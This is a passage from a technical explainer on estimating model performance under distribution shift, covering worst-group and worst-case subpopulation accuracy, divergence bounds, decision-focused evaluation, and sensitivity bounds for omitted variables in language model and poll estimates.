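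Lum and colleagues estimate the variance of the true accuracies by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance of the scores. For ten identical groups, the result is zero on average. If evaluators use the bootstrap to measure uncertainty, resampling adds more noise, so they correct for that too. In a dataset on adults' incomes, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

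Pooling is a poor default for safety decisions. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) aims to minimise the average squared error across groups, and a pooled estimate can do this by accepting some bias to reduce noise. But if one small group really is much worse than the rest, pooling can pull its estimate up towards the average and hide the problem.

Evaluators can avoid the bias of the minimum by using one set of data to find the worst group and a second set to score it. In the ten-group example, the score on the second set would average 80%, whichever group looked worst on the first. When the groups' true accuracies differ, the evaluator may pick the wrong group, so the second score tends to overstate the true worst-group accuracy. It is still an unbiased estimate of the chosen group's accuracy.

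Mussard and colleagues suggest averaging the M lowest group scores. This average is the lowest accuracy over all mixtures in which no group makes up more than 1/M of deployment. With ten identical groups, the three lowest scores average about 74%, compared with 71% for the lowest alone. On five of six datasets with 64 groups each, choosing training settings by the three lowest scores raised the final worst-group accuracy by 1 to 10 points. Some of the smaller gains could be noise.

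### Choosing a model without group labels

Group labels can be expensive, and a method that doesn't need them for training may still need them for choosing a model. *ProME* (2026), for example, trains without group labels but uses them in its validation set. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested choosing models by worst-class accuracy instead. This is a model's lowest accuracy on any of the classes it predicts, such as waterbird and landbird, so evaluators can compute it without group labels.

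The study trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. On six of the datasets, it compared rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that averaged 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave one that averaged 15.0 points below. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points. The worst-class rule probably works because a model that performs poorly on a rare outcome often performs poorly on the rare groups within it too.

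A high worst-group accuracy can come with many false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and worst-case precision is its lowest value across outcomes. Suppose 100 of 2,000 patients are ill:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ill patients | 60% | **85%** |
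| Accuracy on healthy patients | **98%** | 88% |
| Patients flagged as ill | 98 | 313 |
| Flagged patients who are ill | **61%** | 27% |

Model B has the better worst-class accuracy, but most of its alerts are false. Hospitals should therefore look at both numbers.

Adjusted accuracy, which gives every group equal weight, rose with worst-group accuracy in the study. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports the same positive correlation. It uses adjusted accuracy as its main measure, partly because a smooth average of group accuracies makes its mathematical analysis possible. But adjusted accuracy, unlike worst-group accuracy, isn't a lower bound on the accuracy of every group. For example, a model with 98% accuracy in three groups and 60% in the fourth has an adjusted accuracy of 88.5%.

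The 2023 study used small image and text networks, so its ranking of training methods is weak evidence about how those methods would rank on current systems. None of the methods improved performance when deployment included attributes missing from the training data.

### Worst group and worst phrasing

Some evaluators take the worst result for each test question instead of each group. In *The Wording Effect* (August 2026), Thakur, An and colleagues had a language model rephrase 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, changing features such as tone, names or the order of the information. A second language model discarded any version whose correct answer had changed. This left an average of about 20 rephrasings per problem, with fewer for GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark.

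Microsoft's Phi-4 got 93.4% of the original GSM8K problems right. Only 38.2% of the problems were right in every phrasing, and 99.2% were right in at least one. These scores come from taking the minimum and the average in a different order from worst-group accuracy:

- Every phrasing right: take the lowest result for each problem, then average over problems.
- Worst single phrasing: average over problems for each type of phrasing, then take the lowest average.

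The every-phrasing score counts only the problems a model answers correctly in every phrasing, so it can't exceed the accuracy under any single phrasing. It is lower than all of those accuracies unless the problems missed under the worst phrasing include all the problems missed under the others. Suppose there are ten problems and five phrasings, and each phrasing causes one error, on a different problem each time. Accuracy is 90% under every phrasing, but the model gets only 50% of the problems right in all five.

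The 38.2% is therefore a lower bound on Phi-4's accuracy for any mix of the tested phrasings, even if every problem has its least favourable wording. It doesn't predict the accuracy Phi-4 would have if users worded their questions differently. The bound is useful when an attacker can try many wordings, or when a product has to be consistent. For ordinary users, who ask each question in one way, an average over realistic phrasings is a better estimate.

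The every-phrasing score can fall but never rise as evaluators add phrasings. Across all models and benchmarks, answers changed between right and wrong on 67.2% of problems when evaluators used the full set of phrasings. Testing one random rephrasing revealed 30% of those problems, five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%. Scores from studies that use different numbers of phrasings therefore aren't directly comparable.

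Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the original wording. This is partly because a model that scores 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points from rephrasing but can lose up to 93.4. Phi-4 still had the highest GSM8K score of the eight models when a problem counted only if the model solved every phrasing of it. By that measure, Mistral-7B fell to 2.8%, from 48.4% on the original problems. All eight were open models with at most 34 billion parameters, so the size of the drop may not apply to the strongest systems of 2026.

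The exact figures also depend on the language models that wrote and checked the rephrasings. When other models were used for these roles and for grading, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. No human checked whether the rephrasings preserved the answers. In one example, Phi-4 replied that a problem about the thickness of four books didn't give enough information. The paper prints only part of that rephrasing, and that part contains no measurements. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4's answer was correct.

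## The worst subpopulation of a given size: one model, two hospitals

Worst-group accuracy depends on evaluators listing the right groups in advance. They can instead set a minimum size and look for the worst subpopulation that is at least that large, whoever belongs to it. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) shows how to estimate a model's performance on that subpopulation.

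### Averaging over the worst share

The evaluators first choose the attributes that can define a subpopulation, such as age, region or the length of a prompt. Call these attributes Z. They also choose α, the smallest share of the test population that a subpopulation may have. A distribution Q of the attributes is in the set if the test population P splits into Q and a remainder Q′:

P = a · Q + (1 − a) · Q′, with a ≥ α

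This is the same as requiring that no importance weight exceed 1/α. Setting α to one third therefore covers every deployment in which no kind of input becomes more than three times as common as in the test.

The model's mean loss on inputs with attributes z is μ(z). The worst subpopulation that makes up a share α of the test consists of the inputs with the highest μ(z), because swapping any of them for other inputs could not raise the mean loss. Its mean loss, W(α), is the average of μ(Z) over those inputs. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value at risk and use it to measure, for example, a portfolio's mean loss on its worst 5% of days.

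In the three-slice example, the largest importance weight is 3, for slice C, so an α of one third covers the true deployment mix. The worst third of the test for model 1 consists of all of slice C, all of slice B and a small part of slice A:

(10 × 50 + 20 × 80 + 3.33 × 95) / 33.33 = 72.5%

The same calculation gives 81.7% for model 2. Both figures are below the true deployment accuracies of 77.0% and 82.9%, because the worst case triples the shares of both slice B and slice C, while B's share grows only 1.5 times in the real deployment. The bounds still rank the models correctly, and calculating them required only a limit on how much any share could grow, not the deployment shares themselves.

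The bound needs the same assumptions as reweighting: a stable mean loss at each value of Z, and overlap.

### A formula with one unknown

Searching over every possible subpopulation would be impractical with many attributes. An equivalent formula, called the dual, needs a search over only one number, η:

W(α) = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) · mean of max(μ(Z) − η, 0) }

The minimum occurs at the threshold η that separates the worst α share from the rest. Model 1 has losses of 5, 20 and 50% on the three slices, and the threshold for the worst third is 5%. The formula gives 5 + 3 × (0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 45) = 27.5%, or 72.5% accuracy, as before. A wrong threshold of 20% would give a loss of 29%. Because W(α) is the minimum, a wrong η can only overstate the loss, which makes the estimate too cautious.

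The formula uses the mean loss given Z, and replacing it with the losses on individual examples would spoil the comparison. Model 1 gets 12.5% of the test wrong. If a subpopulation could consist of any third of the examples, the worst one would contain every error and have an error rate of 37.5%. The worst third for model 2 would have an error rate of 42.3%, making it look worse than model 1. When answers are either right or wrong, this calculation only multiplies the test error by three (up to 100%), so it gives no more information about robustness than the test mean does.

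### Predicting the loss, then averaging the tail

Evaluators observe whether the model was right about a particular patient, but not its mean loss on all patients with the same attributes. Li and colleagues therefore estimate W(α) in two stages:

1. On one part of the test data, fit a regression that predicts the loss from Z. Use it to find the threshold above which the predicted loss is in the worst α share.
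2. On the other part, average the predicted losses over the worst α share. Then add a correction, which is the sum of (observed loss − predicted loss) over the examples above the threshold, divided by α times the number of examples in this part.

They repeat this with the parts exchanged, so that every example contributes to both stages, and average the results.

Suppose α is 30% and the regression correctly predicts a 20% loss for slice B but predicts 35% for slice C, whose true loss is 50%. Slices B and C make up the worst 30% of the test, with an average predicted loss of 25%. Slice C is a third of this subpopulation and its residual averages 15 points, so the correction adds 5 points and gives the true loss of 30%.

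The corrected estimate is close to the mean observed loss on the held-out examples that the regression placed in the worst share. If the regression places the wrong examples there, the correction doesn't replace them, and the estimated loss will tend to be too low. This could happen if the regression smooths over a small region of very high loss.

Li and colleagues prove that in large samples the corrected estimate is approximately normal, with a standard error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so evaluators can calculate an ordinary confidence interval. The regression can converge more slowly, as long as its largest error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). The proof also requires the mean losses to vary continuously around the threshold, which they don't in the three-slice example because everything in a slice has the same mean loss.

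Another result bounds the error in a finite sample. The bound depends on how well the regression predicts losses on held-out data, and not directly on the number of attributes, so evaluators could even define Z from images or text. But it is proportional to 1/α, includes an unspecified constant, and has a term that halves only when the sample grows sixteenfold. The bound is a reason to trust the method with large datasets, but evaluators couldn't report it as a margin of error.

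### Blood thinners and satellite images

In a simulation, Li and colleagues reversed the correct answers for the 5% of cases with the highest values of one input. With α at 30%, the true worst-case loss was 0.647, and the estimates approached it as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000.

Li and colleagues then compared four models that predict the best dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. The right dose can vary tenfold between patients. Earlier research had found that a linear model was at least as accurate on average as more complex ones, and they tested whether it did worse on small subpopulations. Using all the recorded features as Z, they found that the linear model stayed close to the others even at an α of 5%. This supports using the simplest model. However, on subpopulations of that size, the models' losses were up to six times their averages.

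The most informative experiment used satellite images in 62 categories of land use. Four models had similar accuracy on images from before 2014. The team estimated each model's worst-case loss on 11,483 of those images, using cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The team then measured the models' performance on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Earlier accuracy | Earlier loss | Later accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy, Africa |
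|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 61% | 2.78 | **56%** | **2.84** | **38%** |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59% | **2.44** | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

Average loss on the earlier images would have selected the DenseNet with invariant training, which had the lowest accuracy on the later ones. The worst-case loss favoured CLIP, and its advantage grew as α shrank. CLIP did best on the later images by every measure in the table.

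The method succeeded here, but this is only one case, with four models to choose from. Li and colleagues included CLIP because other researchers had already found it robust, so an informed buyer might have chosen it without the calculation. The later images also may not be a subpopulation of the earlier ones. If they are not, the worst-case loss is a useful warning but not a guaranteed bound.

### One model, two hospitals

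A worst-case calculation can be too pessimistic if it lets everything change. In *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) let only one part of the data change. They studied a sepsis diagnosis model and asked what would happen if clinicians ordered blood tests differently for the same patients.

They split the data into three factors:

p(patient) · p(test order | patient) · p(everything else | patient, test order)

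Here "patient" means the patient's demographics and whether they have sepsis. Only the middle factor may change. The calculation finds the worst α share within each kind of patient, then averages the results over patients in their original proportions. The worst subpopulation therefore has the same ages and rate of sepsis as the original population, but a different pattern of testing.

Suppose 11% of one kind of patient receive a test, and the model is right for 90% of the tested patients and 98% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 97.1%. With an α of 0.39, the worst subpopulation is 39% of these patients. It includes all the tested patients, who make up 28% of it, and the model's accuracy on it is 95.7%.

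The real model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used 17 features of emergency patients at Hospital A, where 2.1% of 278,947 visits involved sepsis. Clinicians ordered a lactate test, which helps detect sepsis, for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, which is in the same network. Patients at the two hospitals had similar ages, and 42% were female at Hospital A, compared with 39% at Hospital B.

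Subbaswamy and colleagues estimated the worst-case accuracy from 10,000 held-out patients at Hospital A. In this report, α is the share of patients in the subpopulation, which they call the "sample proportion" and write as 1 − α. At a share of 0.39, the worst subpopulation had the same test-ordering rate as Hospital B, 23%, so they expected the model's accuracy at Hospital B to be at least the worst-case accuracy for that share.

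The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A. Its accuracy at Hospital B was roughly equal to the predicted worst case and well inside the 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging because the prediction used no diagnoses from Hospital B, only its rate of test orders.

But a matching overall rate doesn't guarantee that Hospital B belongs to the set. With an α of 0.39, test orders can become at most 2.6 times as common for any kind of patient. Hospital B could have ordered three times as many tests for some patients and hardly any more for others, and its accuracy could then have fallen below the bound.

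It is also surprising that accuracy fell as far as the worst case, since clinicians at Hospital B weren't choosing tests to make the model fail. Sepsis was more common at Hospital B, at 2.8% of visits, which may have contributed to the drop, while the calculation held the frequency of sepsis fixed. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would drop from 97.9% accuracy at Hospital A to 97.2% at Hospital B even if both ordered the same tests. The agreement between prediction and result is therefore promising but weak evidence, especially since it comes from a single pair of hospitals.

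The study also used the worst subpopulations to look for unsafe conditions. As the subpopulations got smaller, test orders became less correlated with sepsis. The model would therefore do worse at a hospital that tests patients widely instead of selectively. A second model, trained to be stable when test ordering changes, was significantly more accurate than the original only in subpopulations of 10% or less. Doubling the ordering rate reduced the original model's performance only slightly, so a hospital expecting a change of that size would gain little by switching to the second.

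Whether a patient received a test is a yes-or-no variable, so many patients have the same mean loss and the usual theory doesn't apply. Subbaswamy and colleagues break the ties by adding a tiny random number to each predicted loss, which changes the worst-case loss by no more than the largest number added. Li and colleagues dispute the rest of their theory, arguing that the estimator doesn't properly correct for errors in the threshold. The two groups' estimators use almost the same correction, and the dual formula is nearly flat around the right threshold, so the dispute probably affects the proofs more than the estimates.

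### Choosing the attributes and the size

If Z leaves out an attribute that affects accuracy, the worst subpopulation can look safer than it is. In the warfarin data, prediction errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. Adding attributes makes the bound more conservative and the regression harder to fit. In the satellite experiment, adding the correct category to Z raised the worst-case losses considerably, because some categories are much harder to recognise than others. The higher estimates are appropriate if the mix of categories might change, but too pessimistic if it won't.

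Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the size of a group that the evaluators want to protect. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the total. Evaluators who know more about deployment can instead base α on the largest plausible importance weight. A small α leaves little data. With 10,000 examples and an α of 5%, the estimate depends mainly on about 500 of them.

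An evaluator who can't justify a single α can report the whole curve. For the three-slice example, the worst-case accuracies are:

| Smallest share α | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the test mean) | **87.5%** | 85.9% |
| 50% | 80.0% | **83.8%** |
| 33% | 72.5% | **81.7%** |
| 20% | 65.0% | **79.5%** |
| 10% or less (the worst slice) | 50.0% | **75.0%** |

Model 2 has the better worst case at every α below about 77%. A buyer who wants model 1 would therefore have to believe that deployment will stay very close to the test, or that it will change in model 1's favour.

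The curve also shows how small a subpopulation can be before the model might become unacceptable. Li and colleagues call this size α* and use it as a certificate of robustness, where a smaller value is better. For a required accuracy of 80%, α* is 50% for model 1 and 22.5% for model 2, and only model 2's certificate covers the deployment mix.

A curve helps with the objection that a particular α is too cautious, but not when some subpopulations are difficult for any model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical predictions, points out that the best achievable performance can differ between groups of patients, which makes it hard to define the worst case. All four warfarin models deteriorated in small subpopulations, perhaps because the recorded features don't determine the right dose for some patients, in which case replacing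 the model wouldn't help them.

Comparing the model with an alternative on the same subpopulation is more informative. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared the sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple bedside score for patients at risk of deterioration. On the sepsis model's worst subpopulation of every size, the model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA. By this measure, a hospital already using qSOFA would have a reason to switch even if the model's worst-case accuracy looked poor in isolation.

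### Divergence balls

A minimum subpopulation size is one way to limit how far deployment may differ from the test. More generally, evaluators can choose a measure of difference between distributions, called a divergence, and a radius ρ. They then find the worst mean loss over the "ball" of all distributions with

D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

The sets with a minimum share α are the balls in which D is the logarithm of the largest importance weight and ρ is log(1/α). Other divergences limit the weights on average instead of capping the largest one. The chi-squared divergence, for example, is the mean over the test population of (weight − 1)². If the radius is small enough that no weight would have to be negative, the worst mean loss is

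mean of μ(Z) + √(ρ · variance of μ(Z))

The deployment mix in the three-slice example has a chi-squared divergence of 0.58 from the test. With that radius, the worst-case accuracies are 77.0% and 82.9%, the same as the true values after rounding. The bound is tight because the deployment mix happens to be almost the worst one at that distance. It also depends on knowing the distance. A limit of 0.58 on an average squared weight is much harder to justify to a hospital than a threefold limit on how much more common any kind of patient becomes.

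These balls contain only distributions that overlap with the test. Wasserstein balls can include new inputs, because they measure how far probability has to move from old inputs to new ones. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a bound of this kind under covariate shift:

mean loss in deployment ≤ mean loss in the test + ρ · (steepest change in mean loss per unit of distance)

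If the mean loss can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance and the radius ρ is 0.2, the error rate can rise by no more than 10 percentage points. The evaluator can choose the radius or estimate an upper limit for it from data. But the bound is useful only if the chosen distance measure places similar inputs close together. Two scans of the same patient from different machines might be far apart, and scans with and without a small tumour might be close.

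Evaluators can also avoid fixing the radius. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes an approach in which the loss may exceed a chosen baseline by at most a constant times the distance from the original distribution. The constant, called the fragility, measures how quickly performance can deteriorate with that distance. As with the curve over α, the reader has to judge how much change is likely.

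### Worst for accuracy, or worst for the decision

The worst subpopulation for accuracy may not be the one where the model's errors do the most harm. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, give the example of an emergency room with a limited supply of a treatment. Some patients have outcomes that are hard to predict, but they almost never need the treatment. The model predicts other patients' outcomes more accurately, but their need for the treatment varies widely.

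A search for the day with the lowest accuracy would find one when the emergency room is full of the first kind of patient. Few of these patients need the treatment, so there would be enough for everyone who does, and the model's mistakes would hardly matter. A day with many patients of the second kind could be much worse, because even small errors could mean that the wrong people get the treatment.

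The harm also depends on who else needs the treatment at the same time. Ren and colleagues therefore let the mix of patients change from day to day and within a day, which allows for events such as a respiratory outbreak. They measure the loss from a set of decisions by comparing those decisions with the best allocation possible with perfect information.

Ren and colleagues tested this on US census data, treating each state as a separate allocation problem. In one task, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and a decision-maker had a fixed number of places in a programme to allocate. They searched for the population with the worst classification accuracy and for the one with the worst allocation. On average, the allocation loss in the population with the worst accuracy was only 14% of the loss in the one with the worst allocation. An evaluator who looked only for low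 accuracy would have greatly underestimated how bad the allocation could be.

The worst population also changed when places cost different amounts for different people, even though the predictions stayed the same. Evaluators therefore need to know the number of places and what each one costs before they search for the worst case. The search is still approximate. On problems small enough to check with a standard solver, it usually found at least 80% of the solver's worst-case loss, but sometimes only a little over 60%.

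## Variables nobody measured: bounds for language model scores

Reweighting can correct only for differences that someone has recorded. Before the 2016 US presidential election, many pollsters left education out of their weights, or ignored how it combines with race, which was a main cause of that year's polling errors. Many then added education, but the national polls of 2020 still had some of the largest errors in 40 years. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, cite a review that found unobserved variables probably caused the 2020 errors.

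Language model evaluations can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company tests an assistant on questions from experienced and new users, but doesn't record who wrote each question.

| Writer | Share of test | Share of deployment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| New users | 20% | 50% | 60% |

Accuracy is 84% in the test and 75% in deployment. The company has recorded the topic of each question, but accuracy doesn't depend on the topic, and the topics appear in the same proportions in the test and in deployment. Every topic therefore gets a weight of 1, and the reweighted accuracy is still 84%. Statisticians call the 9-point error omitted variable bias. It arises only if the missing variable affects accuracy and its distribution changes in deployment.

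Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, describe two ways a variable can be omitted. It may lie outside the text, like the writer's experience, or it may be in the text but get lost when software converts the text into a list of numbers to compute the weights. For example, two maths problems with nearly the same words can need different reasoning, but their lists of numbers may be almost identical.

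### A product of five terms

Lin and colleagues start from the doubly robust estimate, which combines weights with a prediction of the loss. With unlimited data, this estimate would give the "short" score, L_short, if the evaluator had only the recorded variables, and the full score, L_full, if the evaluator had every relevant variable. The full score equals the true deployment loss if there is overlap and the mean loss given all the relevant variables stays the same from test to deployment.

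The gap between the two scores comes from errors in the predicted loss and in the weights:

L_full − L_short = test mean of [(full predicted loss − short predicted loss) · (full weight − short weight)]

In the example, the short prediction is a 16% loss for everyone, and the short weight is 1. The full prediction is a 10% loss for experienced users, with a weight of 0.625, and a 40% loss for new users, with a weight of 2.5. The gap is therefore 0.8 × (−0.06) × (−0.375) + 0.2 × 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.09, which is the missing 9 points.

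Without the missing variable, nobody can compute these errors, but an evaluator can limit their size. The bound is

|L_full − L_short| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

| Term | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| σ | How badly the recorded variables predict the loss (the root mean square of loss − predicted loss) | Test data |
| ν | How uneven the weights are (the root mean square of the weights, which is 1 if they are all equal) | Test data and unlabelled deployment data |
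| C_Y | How much the missing variables would improve the predicted loss (C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation they explain) | Judgement |
| C_D | How much they would change the weights (C_D² is the proportional increase in the mean squared weight) | Judgement |
| ρ | How closely the errors in the predicted loss and the weights go together (the size of their correlation, from 0 to 1) | Judgement |

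The last three are sensitivity parameters. They cannot be estimated from the data, so the analyst varies them to see how much a conclusion could change. C_Y cannot exceed 1, but C_D can.

In *Long Story Short* (2021), Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues derived the theory for estimates of cause and effect. If every term has its true value, the product equals the gap exactly. In the example, σ is 0.37, ν is 1, C_Y is 0.33, C_D is 0.75 and ρ is 1, so the product is again 9 points.

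### Computing a bound

Suppose an assistant has 90% accuracy and the recorded variables don't predict its errors. Then σ is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. Suppose also that ν is 1.5, and that the evaluator allows C_Y and C_D to be as high as 0.3 and ρ as high as 1. The bound is

1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.0405

or about 4 percentage points, so accuracy in deployment lies between 86% and 94%. These values allow the missing variables to explain 9% of the remaining variation in the loss and to raise the mean squared weight by 9%. An evaluator who doesn't want to assume anything about C_Y or ρ can set both to 1, which widens the margin to 13.5 points.

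ν also determines the effective sample size, which is the number of examples divided by ν² when the weights average 1. With ν at 1.5, 1,000 examples give about as precise an estimate as 444 equally weighted ones. With equal weights, the 4-point margin would be 2.7 points. Uneven weights therefore increase both the variance of the estimate and its exposure to bias, as Hartman and Huang also point out for polls.

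Keeping the weights even isn't a reason to leave out a relevant variable. If the company had recorded who wrote each question, ν would have risen from 1 to 1.25, but C_D would have fallen to zero and the 9-point error would have disappeared.

The bounds should be centred on the short score, as Chernozhukov and colleagues centre theirs. Lin and colleagues print the worst case as the full score plus the margin, but the inequality bounds the full score by the short score plus the margin. They also note that their method reduces to the ordinary doubly robust one when the product of the sensitivity parameters is zero, which is true only if the bounds are centred on the short score. In the example with two kinds of user, the short loss of 16% plus the margin of 9 points gives the true loss of 25%. The printed formula would give 34%, and nobody could compute it without the missing variable.

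The paper also defines ρ as a squared correlation, but the original theory uses the correlation itself. Squaring it would make the bound too narrow unless ρ is 0 or 1.

### Four tests

Lin and colleagues tested the method on four pairs of datasets.

| Dataset | Test data | Deployment data | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math Reasoning | Competition problems from MATH | Altered problems from MATH-Perturb | Solve the problem |
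| Amazon | Reviews of musical instruments | Reviews of office products | Predict a constructed helpfulness score |
| EmoBank | Sentences that their writers meant to be more positive | Sentences that their writers meant to be less positive | Predict how positive readers find them |
| Hate Speech | Comments from Reddit | Comments from Gab, another social media site | Detect hate speech |

Only the maths test compared the bound with the true deployment performance of a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. MATH-Perturb has a simple version, which changes details such as the numbers, and a hard version, which changes the reasoning a problem needs. The team computed the weights and predicted losses from several representations of the text, including counts of word categories, older language models such as BERT, and GPT-4.1 itself.

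The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the hard one. As the team raised the sensitivity parameters, the worst-case estimate got worse until it matched the true performance. But the team used labels from MATH-Perturb to find the matching values. Almost any optimistic estimate will match the truth if the margin is wide enough, so the match shows how strong the missing variables would have to be, not whether an evaluator could have chosen the right margin in advance.

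For every representation, the matching values were much larger on the hard version. GPT-4.1's representation had the smallest values there, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that it captures more of the difference in reasoning. This interpretation is plausible, but the values are small partly because the matching value is the remaining error divided by σ · ν, and GPT-4.1's representation had a much larger ν. A representation that separated the datasets by an irrelevant detail, like the date on a photograph, would also have a large ν.

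The estimate of ν² was negative for Empath, one set of word categories. A mean of squares can't be negative, so the bound for Empath means little. Lin and colleagues suggest that overlap may have failed badly.

### Benchmarking the parameters

Evaluators can get a rough idea of plausible values for the sensitivity parameters by pretending that a known variable is missing. Lin and colleagues did this for EmoBank and Hate Speech. They treated simple word-based features as the short representation and richer features from a language model called MPNet as the full one, then computed the parameters from the difference. When no richer representation is available, they suggest removing some features from the existing one and measuring the effect. Both methods estimate how much information from the text a representation loses, but they don't measure facts that were never in the text, such as the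 writer's age.

The team then trained simple linear models to minimise the worst-case loss, trying 11 values of ρ · C_Y · C_D. As the value increased, deployment performance first improved over ordinary doubly robust training, then declined as the assumption became too pessimistic. The gain was largest at about 0.8 for EmoBank and 0.06 for Hate Speech, but a developer would need deployment labels to find these values.

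The Amazon test was a cleaner check because the team could compute the true parameters. They built the helpfulness score from ten known text features and hid a random selection of them in each of 100 runs. The method's advantage over ordinary doubly robust training grew with the strength of the hidden features. The method therefore works when the parameters are right, but evaluators will rarely know them.

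Overlap can also fail for the missing variable itself. In EmoBank, the team assigned sentences to the two datasets by how positive the writer meant them to be, the same variable they expected to be missing. If GPT-4.1 had seen every MATH problem in training but none from MATH-Perturb, the MATH test would contain no unfamiliar problems. In both cases C_D has no finite value and the guarantee doesn't apply, although the method may still improve the estimate.

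### How strong the missing variable must be

Evaluators can't estimate the sensitivity parameters from the data, so a developer can choose small values and report a narrow margin, while a critic can choose large ones and call the score worthless. Evaluators can avoid choosing values by reporting how large the parameters must be to reverse a decision.

Suppose a buyer requires 85% accuracy and the assistant's short score is 90%. If σ is 0.3 and ν is 1.5, the product of ρ, C_Y and C_D would have to reach 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11, to erase the 5-point lead. If ρ is 1 and C_Y and C_D are equal, each of those two would have to be about 0.33. The buyer can then ask whether any unrecorded difference between the test and their users could be that strong. The calculation should also allow for sampling error. If the lower confidence limit for the short score is 88%, a product of about 0.07 is enough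 to bring that limit down to 85%.

The robustness value combines C_Y and C_D into one number. It is the smallest share that the missing variables must explain of both the remaining variation in the loss and the variation in the full weights, when ρ is 1. With a = [lead / (σ · ν)]², it is

½ · [√(a² + 4a) − a]

which is 10.5% for the buyer's 5-point lead.

Hartman and Huang calculated a similar value for two polls from October 2020, one of 770 likely or early voters in Michigan and one of 619 in North Carolina. They first weighted the polls by age, gender, race, education, party and whether respondents were born-again Christians. Their formula uses the variance of the weights instead of ν², so its values aren't directly comparable with the buyer's 10.5%.

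| | Michigan | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic lead in the weighted poll | 4.57 points | −0.37 points |
| Democratic lead in the election | 2.78 points | −1.35 points |
| Robustness value | 11% | 1% |
| Strength needed to reverse the result, compared with party | 2.4 times | 0.3 times |

Party is one of the strongest predictors of how Americans vote. In Michigan, a missing variable would have to be more than twice as strong as party, and push the estimate in the opposite direction, to change the predicted winner. In North Carolina, a variable less than a third as strong would be enough. Both polls predicted the right winner, so a low robustness value doesn't mean a result is wrong.

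The comparison with known variables can also give false reassurance. If none of the recorded variables matters much, a missing one could easily be several times stronger. Hartman and Huang therefore don't propose a cutoff for a safe robustness value, and they warn that the method depends on knowing the subject. Researchers know much more about what predicts votes than about what predicts a language model's mistakes.

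Known variables can also help in choosing a value for ρ. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated that eligibility for a 401(k), a US retirement savings plan, raises people's financial assets by about $9,000, with a robustness value of 5.4% after allowing for sampling error. A missing variable as strong as income could overturn the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. When they treated each recorded variable as missing in turn, ρ never exceeded 0.5. Using 0.5 instead of 1 halves the margin, though an unrecorded variable could still have a higher ρ.

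The judgement is much easier when the missing variable is available for the test but not for deployment. Hartman and Huang knew which Michigan respondents were following the election very closely, but not how common such people were among voters. They varied the assumed share from 0 to 100%, and the predicted lead barely moved. The company in the first example could ask its test users how experienced they are. Accuracy would fall below 80% only if new users wrote more than a third of the questions in deployment, and its product team can probably judge whether that is likely.

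### Estimating hidden shifts from visible ones

Recorded differences may also suggest how large the unrecorded ones are. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examined 680 psychology and social science studies, in which researchers at 65 sites repeated the same experiments to test 25 hypotheses. It used the results at one site to predict those at another. Reweighting on variables such as age, gender and education gave prediction intervals that missed the actual result too often, so the sites also differed in ways that these variables didn't explain.

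Jin and colleagues measured the shift in recorded variables and the unexplained shift on a standardised scale, and found that the unexplained shift was often smaller. Using the recorded shift as a limit on the unexplained one gave intervals that were reliable and much narrower than worst-case intervals.

Evaluators could use this pattern to set a margin without deployment labels, but Jin and colleagues expect it only where the two populations differ in many small, accidental ways. They say it may fail, for example, when one study recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. Benchmark builders usually choose questions deliberately, for instance because the answers are easy to grade, so the difference between a benchmark and real use is probably more like that case than like a careful replication.

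## Scores that go out of date: twelve dated benchmarks

When test items are dated, evaluators can track how a model's accuracy has changed over time and use that history to predict its accuracy in the next period. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. The estimand is accuracy on next year's or next month's items, so Q is the coming period and the test data are a mixture of earlier periods.

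### A fixed model with changing scores

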